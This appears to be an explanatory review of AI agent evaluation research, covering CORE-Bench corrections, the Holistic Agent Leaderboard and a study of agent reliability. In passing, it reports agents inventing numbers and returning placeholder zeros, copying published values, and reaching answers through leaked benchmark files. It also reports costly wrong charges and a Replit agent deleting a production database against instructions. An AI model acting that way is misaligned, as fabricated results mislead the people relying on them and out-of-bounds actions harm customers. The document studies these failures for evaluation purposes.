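| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | $412 | 42.2% | $332 |

Each score comes from one run. Opus 4.1 solved only four more tasks with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, which could be chance, but Opus 4.5 solved 16 more with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent.

Carlini had also found faults in the grading. The team checked the rejected answers by hand and accepted eight of them. Some differed from the expected number only by a tiny rounding error, but the grader rejected them because its range of accepted values had no width. Others were reasonable readings of a vague question. The team removed a ninth task because it required a dataset that was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95.5%, and Kapoor declared the hard level solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*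 on December 3, 2025. The published counts are off by one, though this does not affect the conclusion. The 35 original successes and eight corrections would make 43 of the remaining 44 tasks, or 97.7%.

The faults had gone unnoticed because weak agents seldom got far enough to trigger them. When the best score was about 20%, agents had actually failed most of the tasks that were graded as failures.

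All of these corrections raised the score. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later looked for unearned successes as well, in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20, with four tasks in both groups. One question asked for the label of a blue line, which an agent could guess because a common charting program draws its first line in blue. Another asked for a number an agent could get by counting rows in a data file, without running the paper's code. The 95.5% may therefore overstate how often Opus 4.5 reproduced a paper.

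Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10, for a total of 39. On this corrected version, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7% and the best agent scored 100%, so agents had solved the benchmark even without the shortcuts.

### Why the scaffold mattered

Kapoor wrote that the team was unsure why Claude Code did so much better and offered two guesses. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weak models but hindered strong ones. The 2026 results on the corrected version fit neither guess well:

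| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode (open source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% |

Opus 4.6, the newer Claude model, did best with CORE-Agent, the scaffold that supposedly hindered strong models. For Opus 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank from 36 points to less than eight, mostly because its CORE-Agent score nearly doubled. The tasks and grading had changed, and the settings may have too, so some of the original gap may have come from the benchmark rather than the scaffold.

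CORE-Agent also had more time, with five hours per task compared with 45 minutes for the other scaffolds. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts, including one in which Opus 4.6 had computed the right answer but not submitted it.

GPT-5.4's results are the clearest evidence that a scaffold can hide a model's ability. GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but solved each of them in at least one other scaffold. In one of these tasks, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex, it ran the paper's script, which crashed because a file path was too long for one of the script's components. GPT-5.4 found the cause, changed one setting and got the right answer.

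Across all scaffolds, agents that repaired the specific fault and kept the original code succeeded 95% of the time, while those that rewrote the code succeeded 68% of the time. Harder tasks probably force more rewrites, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was nearly the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches. Codex made direct repairs in 82% of its runs and CORE-Agent in 49%.

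Even updating a scaffold can change the result. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one version of Codex than in a later one. A scaffold that is better on one benchmark also isn't necessarily better on another, since recent models do very well on SWE-bench Verified with the minimal mini-SWE-agent.

### Low scores as evidence of safety

A benchmark score belongs to a model, a scaffold and a grader together. Let $T(m, s)$ be the share of tasks that model $m$ really completes in scaffold $s$. The grader then adds its own errors:

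$$\text{score} = T(m, s) - \text{correct answers rejected} + \text{wrong answers accepted}$$

Even with a perfect grader, the score shows only what the model can do in one scaffold. The model can do at least as well with the best scaffold, and possibly much better. A genuine success therefore proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may be due to the scaffold.

This matters when a company or a government treats a low score as a reason to release a model with fewer safeguards. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can run unfamiliar research code. That skill isn't dangerous in itself, but it is part of AI research, and safety policies track how much of that research AI systems could automate. Inspect Evals, the UK government's open library of evaluations, includes the benchmark as *core bench*. If a safety policy had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on the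 hard level, the same model, Opus 4.5, would have been exempt in November 2025 and far over the limit in December.

An evaluator can reduce this risk by trying several scaffolds, including the developer's own, and by reading the failed runs. It also helps to count a task as one the model can do if it succeeds with any scaffold. By that measure, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 reach 100% on the corrected CORE-Bench. An untried scaffold might still do better, but a low score is much stronger evidence that a model can't do the tasks if it scores low with several good scaffolds and the failures come from its own mistakes, not from timeouts or broken links.

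### What reproducing a paper shows about doing science

Siegel and colleagues described reproduction as a necessary step towards agents that do new research. Agents can now do this, which removes one reason to doubt that they could do research. But the benchmark does not test whether an agent can choose a question, design an experiment or judge whether a finding is true. If the original code contains a mistake, a perfect agent will reproduce it. Every paper in the benchmark was already known to be reproducible, and the agent had to recover only a few results from each.

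Within those limits, agents can also reproduce papers outside the original benchmark. The team had earlier criticized its benchmark because the test papers came from the same disciplines as the public ones. Nadgir and colleagues therefore assembled 19 more tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, and 12 versions of Codex scored between 84% and 100% on them.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test with 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 93.4% of the tasks and got every answer right for 78% of the papers. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex solved 62.1% of the tasks. It had scored 97.4% on the corrected CORE-Bench, so its lower score here may be partly due to the setup, which blocked web searches.

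Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right response was to report this. Both agents did so every time when they had only the available code and data. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave them the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the number from the paper. An agent that does this will confirm a result that nobody can reproduce.

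Nadgir and colleagues also measured how much an agent helps a person. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with Codex and 25 without AI. Sessions without AI took about 2.1 times as long, and five reached the three-hour limit. The researchers matched the published result in 18 sessions with Codex and 15 without it. The participants were co-authors and knew when they had an agent, so their expectations may have influenced the times.

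The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. In one of the others, it ran the code on the wrong data sample until the researcher told it to check the paper.

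## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: comparing models, scaffolds and costs

An outsider discovered Claude Opus 4.5's jump on CORE-Bench when they happened to try another scaffold. Finding such effects systematically requires running the same models in several scaffolds on several benchmarks, which hardly anyone had done. The CITP team reviewed published results on nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested at least four of the team's chosen models in the same scaffold. The team built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to fill this gap.

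### How the harness runs an agent

Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take several more weeks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues describe a harness that only requires an agent to have a Python function called `run` that receives tasks and returns answers. Inside that function, the agent can use any tools and make any number of model calls. The benchmark supplies the task data and scoring program separately, so researchers can run the same agent on several benchmarks.

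For a SWE-bench task, the harness starts a new virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Microsoft's cloud, copies in the agent's code and the task files, and calls `run`. When the agent returns a patch or runs out of time, the harness saves any patch and the logs, deletes the machine and scores the result. It can do this on hundreds of machines at once, which shortens an evaluation from weeks to hours. Developers can also use Docker containers or their own computers for smaller jobs.

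A logging program called Weave records every model call, along with its token counts and task. The harness then calculates the cost from a price list. Visitors to the leaderboard can enter new prices and see how the comparison changes, which partly addresses the objection that dollar costs go out of date.

The companies that serve the models caused some of the worst problems. Together AI, which hosts open models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so runs from before and after the switch are not comparable. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other hosts, could by default send successive calls to copies of a model that were compressed by different amounts. Some agents also failed silently when they hit a company's request limit, and the harness counted these failures as wrong answers.

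### Nine models on nine benchmarks

The team considered 30 benchmarks and chose nine. It had made CORE-Bench, and Narasimhan and Yao had helped create three others: SWE-bench, τ-bench (also written TAU-bench) and USACO. The nine models ranged in price from Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 per million input tokens, to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 10 cents. Three of them ran at two reasoning settings, which makes 12 configurations. The team ran 21,730 rollouts for about $40,000.

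These are the best scores in the paper's main comparison:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Best score | Model | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Answers questions that take long web searches | 33 | 38.8% | o3 | $15 |
| GAIA | Answers questions with search and reasoning | 165 | 62.8% | GPT-5 | $360 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on live websites | 300 | 42.3% | GPT-5 | $171 |
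| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces research papers | 45 | 51.1% | Claude Opus 4.1 | $412 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyzes scientific data | 102 | 33.3% | o3 | $12 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | 9.2% | o3 | $111 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes GitHub issues | 50 | 54.0% | o4-mini, low reasoning (tied) | $259 |
| USACO | Solves programming contest problems | 307 | 69.7% | GPT-5 | $64 |
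| τ-bench, airline tasks | Serves airline customers | 50 | 56.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $42 |

On Online Mind2Web the team used Claude Sonnet 4 in place of Opus 4.1, which it estimated would have cost $20,000.

A model's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Kapoor and colleagues calculated the rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.46. SWE-bench Verified Mini agreed well with CORE-Bench (0.77) but hardly at all with USACO (0.09), although USACO also tests programming. Each figure is imprecise because there were so few models, but the results give little support for treating one coding score as a measure of general programming ability.

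### What the extra money bought

Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost for only one of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench. On AssistantBench, it cost $780 with high reasoning and scored 13.8%, while o3 cost $15 and scored 38.8%.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, on seven benchmarks, but a place on the frontier does not require high accuracy. HAL starts the frontier at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a user can always choose to use no agent, so the agent with the most accuracy per dollar is always on it. On SciCode, Gemini was on the frontier with one problem solved out of 65.

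The prices that companies charge also affect which models are on the frontier. When the team plotted accuracy against tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it ran on. Prices can change quickly, and o3's had fallen by 80% since its release.

On Online Mind2Web, two agents with similar scores had very different costs. GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct, which works from screenshots, scored 42.3% for $171. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, which controls the browser through automation software, scored 40.0% for $1,577. Only seven tasks out of 300 separate the two, which could easily be chance, but one cost nine times as much as the other. Since both the model and the scaffold differ, it helps to look at the other combinations:

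| Model | SeeAct | Cost | Browser-Use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | $171 | 32.0% | $736 |
| o3 | 39.0% | $259 | 29.0% | $372 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | $271 | 36.3% | $237 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | $246 | 40.0% | $1,577 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | $292 | 38.3% | $926 |

Most of the extra cost comes from the scaffold. Switching from SeeAct to Browser-Use multiplied Sonnet 4's cost by six and raised its score by about three points. The same switch quadrupled GPT-5's cost and lowered its score by ten points. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models do better in SeeAct, although GPT-4.1 is an exception.

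On SciCode, models sometimes did worse with a scaffold and tools than without. The best agent, o3 with tools, solved six problems for $111. With low reasoning, o4-mini also solved six when it was given only the problem and wrote an answer, for $1.74 in total. With tools, it solved three for $46. A difference of three problems is weak evidence, but it fits the HumanEval re-test, where simple baselines matched much more expensive agents.

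### Specialized and general scaffolds

The team also wrote a general scaffold with a web browser, a search engine, a shell, a Python interpreter and a file editor. It stays almost the same across benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, SWE-agent beat it in 11 of 12 comparisons, and on CORE-Bench, CORE-Agent beat it in nine of 12. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

Kapoor and colleagues take this to mean that a general scaffold greatly reduces accuracy, but some of the gaps look too large for that explanation. With SWE-agent, o3 fixed 46% of the 50 issues for $483, while with the general scaffold it fixed none and cost $586. It probably failed because of a technical mismatch with the general scaffold, such as in the required answer format.

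On GAIA, the general scaffold beat the specialized one with six of the nine configurations that ran in both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.4% with the general scaffold and 37.0% with the specialized one. The team left this comparison out of its main analysis because it had not run every model with both scaffolds. The advantage of specialized scaffolds may therefore depend on which scaffolds the team compared.

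The paper's τ-bench results come only from the general scaffold, with which o4-mini with high reasoning scored 18%. The team later added a scaffold made for the benchmark. HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* lists o4-mini at 56% with that scaffold, tied for first place with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and costing about a quarter as much.

### More reasoning, mixed results

In the paper's own tables, more reasoning lowered accuracy in 17 of 36 comparisons, slightly less than half. Accuracy stayed the same in four and rose in 15. The abstract overstates this result when it lists "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" among the paper's surprising findings. Only by including the four ties does the count reach a majority, 21 of 36.

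The high setting also allowed little reasoning. For Anthropic's models the limit was 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, and the other setting turned reasoning off. OpenAI does not publish what its settings mean. The experiment therefore tests a small amount of extra reasoning and is poor evidence about models that reason at much greater length.

On τ-bench, which tests customer service, the effect of more reasoning also depended on the scaffold. High reasoning hurt these models in the general scaffold, where Opus 4.1 had the largest drop, from 54% to 32%. In the newer scaffold, it raised Opus 4.1 from 50% to 52%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44% to 52% and o4-mini from 36% to 56%.

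The largest gain is also uncertain. In the paper, o4-mini's score on USACO rises from 30.9% at the low setting to 58.0% at the high one. The front page of Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard now lists 53.1% and 64.8% for the same settings and scaffold. The 22-point difference between the two low-setting scores is too large to be chance on 307 problems, so something in the setup probably changed.

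### Reading the logs by machine

A score does not show how an agent got its answers, and nobody can read thousands of long runs by hand. The team therefore used Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, in which a language model reads each run and flags behavior described in a written rubric. GPT-5 read 2,184 runs on four benchmarks, using rubrics for violations of instructions, tool errors, recovery from errors, checking of results, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts.

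To validate the flags, the researchers read samples of the runs GPT-5 had flagged under three of the rubrics. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags on AssistantBench, all 31 on CORE-Bench and 94% of 36 on τ-bench. On one rubric, they also compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4. The two models' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. These checks show that a flag is usually right, but not how many cases GPT-5 missed. The three rubrics also didn't include the one for shortcuts.

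The shortcuts took several forms. On AssistantBench, the team found eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer online, either in the benchmark's own data on the website Hugging Face or in a research paper. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, by co-author Kirgis (2025), shows how Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the answers after the dataset turned up in an ordinary web search. Finding an answer is not always cheating, since in two of the paper's examples the agent continued without using it.

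Other agents made up results. On CORE-Bench, DeepSeek V3 failed to run a paper's script, so it wrote invented numbers into the script. On SciCode, Gemini 2.0 Flash returned a table of zeros instead of calculating a set of physical quantities. Made-up results may still pass a test that happens to expect those values.

The logs also show what successful agents did differently. Kapoor and colleagues estimated how each behavior was related to success, after adjusting for the benchmark, the model, the task and the length of the run. Checking the result multiplied the odds of success by 1.87. For an agent that would otherwise succeed 30% of the time, this means

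$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 1.87 \approx 0.80, \qquad \frac{0.80}{1 + 0.80} \approx 44\%$$

This estimate may not be causal, although the paper presents it that way. An agent that is stuck has no result to check, so part of the link probably exists because progress leads to checking. The team acknowledges a similar problem with its analysis of failures, because it could not correct an error and rerun the agent from that point.

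### The leak in the τ-bench scaffold

The most serious fault the log analysis found was in the evaluation itself. The team had first run τ-bench with a scaffold from the benchmark's official repository. This scaffold puts worked examples in the agent's prompt, and some of the examples were tasks from the test, so the models could in effect see some of the answers.

The team had already spent about $1,000 on these runs, but it excluded the scores from its analysis. Kapoor and colleagues describe the leak in the preprint they posted in October 2025. According to the leaderboard's notice, the scores were removed on December 8.

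The scores alone would not have revealed the problem, because a leak can produce the same high scores as a good agent. The team had also taken the scaffold from the benchmark's creators, which is normally the safest choice. HAL now publishes all of its logs so that others can look for similar faults, and encrypts them to keep the benchmark tasks they contain out of future models' training data.

### Equal scores, unequal damage

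Before discarding the τ-bench runs, the team found several costly mistakes through log analysis. Opus 4.1 paid for a booking with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the payment. With high reasoning, it charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. DeepSeek V3 booked a return flight from the wrong city. The airline and its customers were simulated. The leak should have made these agents look better, so it doesn't explain the mistakes.

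The benchmark gives each of these runs a zero. It gives the same zero to an agent that realizes it cannot complete a booking and passes the customer to an employee. If failure of type $k$ happens with probability $p_k$ and costs $c_k$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \sum_k p_k, \qquad \text{expected loss} = \sum_k p_k\, c_k$$

Accuracy does not measure the cost of an agent's failures. Suppose two agents each complete 56 of 100 bookings. The first passes the other 44 to an employee, at $5 each, for a total of $220. The second passes 34 to an employee and charges the wrong card for the other ten, which cost $500 each to fix. Its total is $5,170, more than 20 times as much.

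An agent with a higher score can also be the worse choice. One that completes 60 bookings but charges ten wrong cards is worse for the airline than one that completes 56 and hands over the rest. People choosing an agent for work that involves payments or deletions therefore need to know how it fails, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

### Small samples and faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified Mini shows how uncertain many of the scores are. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, published this subset of 50 tasks to make testing cheaper. It takes up 5 gigabytes, compared with 130 for the full set of 500, according to EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_mini*, which describes the tasks as carefully selected to match the full set in difficulty. HAL calls them a random sample. In either case, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ independent tasks is roughly

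$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

A score of 54% therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points in each direction. On 500 tasks, the margin would be about four points.

Repeated runs confirm that the scores are noisy. HAL's page on the subset, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists two runs of Opus 4.1 in SWE-agent, which scored 54% and 68%. One run cost twice as much as the other. Of the 33 agents on that page, 31 have only one run. The leaderboard's front page shows the 68% score for Opus 4.1 alongside the average cost of the two runs, which makes the agent look better than the full figures would.

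HAL's cost figures are also biased. Companies charge less for input that a model has recently read, and SWE-agent takes advantage of this, but HAL counts every token at full price, so SWE-agent's real costs are lower than the listed ones.

The HAL team later found faults in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys or instructions that contradict the airline's rules, according to its page *τ-bench (airline, original)*. It now also offers a set of the other 26, described in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Zhu and colleagues had shown that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the original tasks, which is higher than the scores of nine of the 12 configurations in HAL's main comparison.

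Many failures had little to do with the model. In more than half of the failed runs on AssistantBench, the browser or the scaffold appears to have crashed. The benchmark's instructions were also to leave the answer blank if agents could not find it, while the scaffold's were to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong.

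A low score can therefore reflect the setup rather than the model, as on CORE-Bench. On GAIA, the best agent solved 65% of the questions, but 96% were solved by at least one of the 23 agents. On Online Mind2Web, the figures were 42% and 88%. The higher figures include some lucky guesses, but they show that few of these tasks were beyond the agents of 2025.

The rankings are now out of date. They cover models from 2025 at September 2025 prices, and newer models solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. The results about scaffolds, cost and logs are less dated because they compare agents that ran under similar conditions.

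HAL also has no cybersecurity benchmark, because the team found one too difficult to integrate. Its website lists safety researchers among HAL's intended users and offers to show them what real-world threats would cost. Cybersecurity is one of the most important omissions for that purpose.

### The pause, and other rankings that include cost

In the paper, the team planned to keep running new models for two years. The website has since grown to 26,597 rollouts, but the team has paused updates with new models while it works on measuring reliability. The best score on SWE-bench Verified Mini is still 72%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kirgis is also leading a project with other evaluation groups that proposes log analysis as a standard way to check whether an agent's results are credible.

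Other organizations now publish costs with their scores. Vals AI listed a cost per task in its results for SWE-bench Verified. Galileo, a company that sells evaluation software, includes cost in its ranking of how well models use tools. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* is the closest to HAL in purpose. It reports quality and cost and comes with open software for repeating the tests, but it focuses on whether one agent can do many different jobs without special adjustments. The SWE-bench team's default leaderboard keeps the scaffold fixed, so it cannot show whether a model would do better with a different scaffold.

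## The reliability study: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Most scores on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard come from running an agent once on each task. Anyone who wants to use the agent also needs to know whether it would succeed again. The CITP team's study of this question builds on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Yao and Narasimhan made with two co-authors at Sierra.

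### τ-bench and the chance of succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on customer service, with GPT-4 playing the customer. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a written company policy. The benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the customer wants to know how much each option would save before choosing the better one. To pass, the agent must mention both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64, and record the return of the bottle without changing anything else in the database. The scorer does not check whether the agent asked the customer to confirm, though the shop's policy requires it.

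GPT-4 words the customer's messages differently each time, so repeated runs of one task show how well the agent handles ordinary variation. An existing measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits coding problems with good tests, where an agent can discard its failed attempts, but an airline can't do that with a wrong booking. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. The agent in the earlier retrying example, which succeeds in 60% of its attempts, has a pass@5 of about 99% but a pass^5 of $0.6^5$, or about 8%.

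To estimate pass^k, they run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ runs contain only successes:

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum k} = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if it had a 61% chance of solving every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. So it solved some tasks reliably but gave inconsistent results on many others.

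### Four dimensions and twelve measures

pass^k covers only one kind of unreliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and found four concerns that keep coming up. A reactor's protection system has to respond the same way every time (consistency). Car makers test what happens when a sensor fails (robustness). Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures in advance (predictability). Aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (safety). The team turned these concerns into twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1:

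| Dimension | Measure | What it asks about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Does it get the same result each time it runs a task? |
| | Action types | Does it use the same mix of actions? |
| | Action order | Does it take them in the same order? |
| | Resources | Does it use similar amounts of time and money? |
| Robustness | Faults | Does it still succeed when tools fail? |
| | Environment | Does it still succeed when data formats or tool names change? |
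| | Prompt | Does it still succeed when the user rewords the request? |
| Predictability | Calibration | When it is 80% confident, does it succeed 80% of the time? |
| | Discrimination | Is it more confident on tasks it solves than on tasks it fails? |
| | Brier score | How close is its confidence to what happened? |
| Safety | Compliance | How often does it avoid breaking a rule? |
| | Harm | How mild are the violations when it does break one? |

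Outcome consistency depends on $p$, the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \text{average over tasks of } (2p - 1)^2$$

An agent that solves a task in four runs out of five has $p = 0.8$ and scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$ on it. Three successes out of five give 0.04, and five out of five give 1.

The February 2026 preprint used a faulty version of this formula, which gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. Four readers noticed the mistake independently, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. Outcome consistency scores ranged from 30% to 75% in the preprint and now range from 55% to 87% on the dashboard, at least partly because of the correction.

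Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without artificial faults:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with faults}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent that drops from 70% to 63% scores 0.9, as does one that drops from 20% to 18%. The other two robustness measures work the same way.

The Brier score uses the agent's stated confidence $c$ on each task and the result $y$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

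$$\text{Brier score} = 1 - \text{average over tasks of } (c - y)^2$$

An agent that is 90% sure loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The study measures predictability with this score alone, because it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

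Each rule violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. On τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke a rule in 5.1% of its runs, with an average severity of 0.625, so it scored $1 - 0.051 \times 0.625 = 0.968$, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2*.

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% needs a separate warning. But the safety score is also an average, so that agent would score 0.99. The severity weights hide disasters too, because destroying a company's data counts only four times as much as a minor slip. Finding such cases requires looking at the individual violations.

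### How the team tested 15 models

The conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The preprint had 14 models and covered 18 months. Both versions use GAIA's search-and-reasoning questions and τ-bench's airline tasks. The main τ-bench results use only the 26 tasks without known errors.

According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which removes most of the deliberate randomness. The team also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In other runs, the team made tools fail or changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for rule violations,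 such as a refund of the wrong amount.

Before the final version, the team found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The file with each question also contained the answer, and agents could open the folder it was in. Some agents went to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team closed these routes and repaired the scaffold, which had been failing on every task with an Excel file. HAL's own τ-bench runs had a different leak, through worked examples in the prompt.

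### How much accuracy and reliability rose

The dashboard's averages for the oldest model and for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, show the pattern:

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Outcome consistency alone | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Safety (not in the overall figure) | 0.77 | 0.98 |

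Accuracy rose by 54 points and reliability by 15. This comparison somewhat overstates progress, because Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024. Among all 15 models, the highest accuracy is 80.0% and the highest reliability is 0.87.

Points are a poor way to compare the two, though, because reliability started much closer to its maximum. GPT-5.5's failure rate is about 65% lower than Claude 3 Haiku's, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is about 48% smaller. Reliability has still improved less by this measure, but the gap is much narrower.

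Nearly all of the gain in reliability came from predictability. Without it, GPT-5.5 would be hardly more reliable than Claude 3 Haiku. Some of the gain in predictability may just reflect higher accuracy. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task has a Brier score (scaled so that higher is better) of 0.32 if it solves 17% of the tasks and 0.76 if it solves 71%. The score rises because the agent's confidence is closer to its accuracy, even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. The team describes its measures as independent of accuracy, but this one clearly depends on it.

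Progress in reliability also differed between the benchmarks. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 solved 60.3% of the tasks with a reliability of 0.81. GPT-5.5, released four months later, reached 79.5% and 0.89, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for that model. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than earlier models but no more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behavior easier, while an open-ended web search can go wrong in many more ways.

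In the press report *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, Kahn (2026) wrote that the preprint found reliability improving half as fast as accuracy on GAIA and one-seventh as fast on τ-bench. The conference version instead finds slower reliability progress on GAIA than on τ-bench. The corrections to the formula and the GAIA setup may have changed the order, or Kahn may have switched the two benchmarks.

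In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, so the study has no results for anything released after May.

### Results for each dimension

Agents were more consistent in the kinds of actions they took than in the order of those actions. Their use of time and money varied a lot between repeated runs of the same task, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a larger model can solve a task in more ways and does not always use the same one.

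Differences in temperature settings may also have hidden some of the newer models' progress in consistency. Many of the older models ran at a temperature of zero, which makes their answers more repeatable. Users cannot set the temperature of models trained to reason at length, so the team left them on their default settings. The team still found that reasoning models were more reliable overall.

On robustness, most agents coped well with broken tools, and eight of the 15 scored 1.00. The test was gentle, however. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but the published code then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The share of calls that actually fail is therefore

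$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

An agent can do well on this test without being good at recovering from faults, because the software does most of the recovering for it.

Rewording the request hurt performance more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. The effect was larger on GAIA, where a small misunderstanding can lead an agent to a completely different search. But the rewordings were not always equivalent to the original. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

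Results on predictability were mixed. Newer models, particularly Claude models, were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their average success rate. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and solves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Such an agent would score 0.5 on discrimination. The 15 models scored between 0.54 and 0.75, with the most accurate model scoring lowest.

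Most agents were poor at judging their own work. Nine of the 15 models had Brier scores below 0.75, which is worse than they would have done by always answering "50%". GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on τ-bench, the same as it would have scored by stating its average success rate, 79.5%, after every task.

Safety improved most clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, while GPT-5.2 did so in 5%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. These results depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and the team acknowledges that a model used as a judge is not fully reliable.

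Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their measures could have given warning of real accidents. In 2025, for example, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to. The researchers say that tests of harm and of reworded instructions would have revealed the weakness. This is plausible, but they matched the measures to the accidents afterwards and did not test the agents involved.

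### Where the measures can mislead

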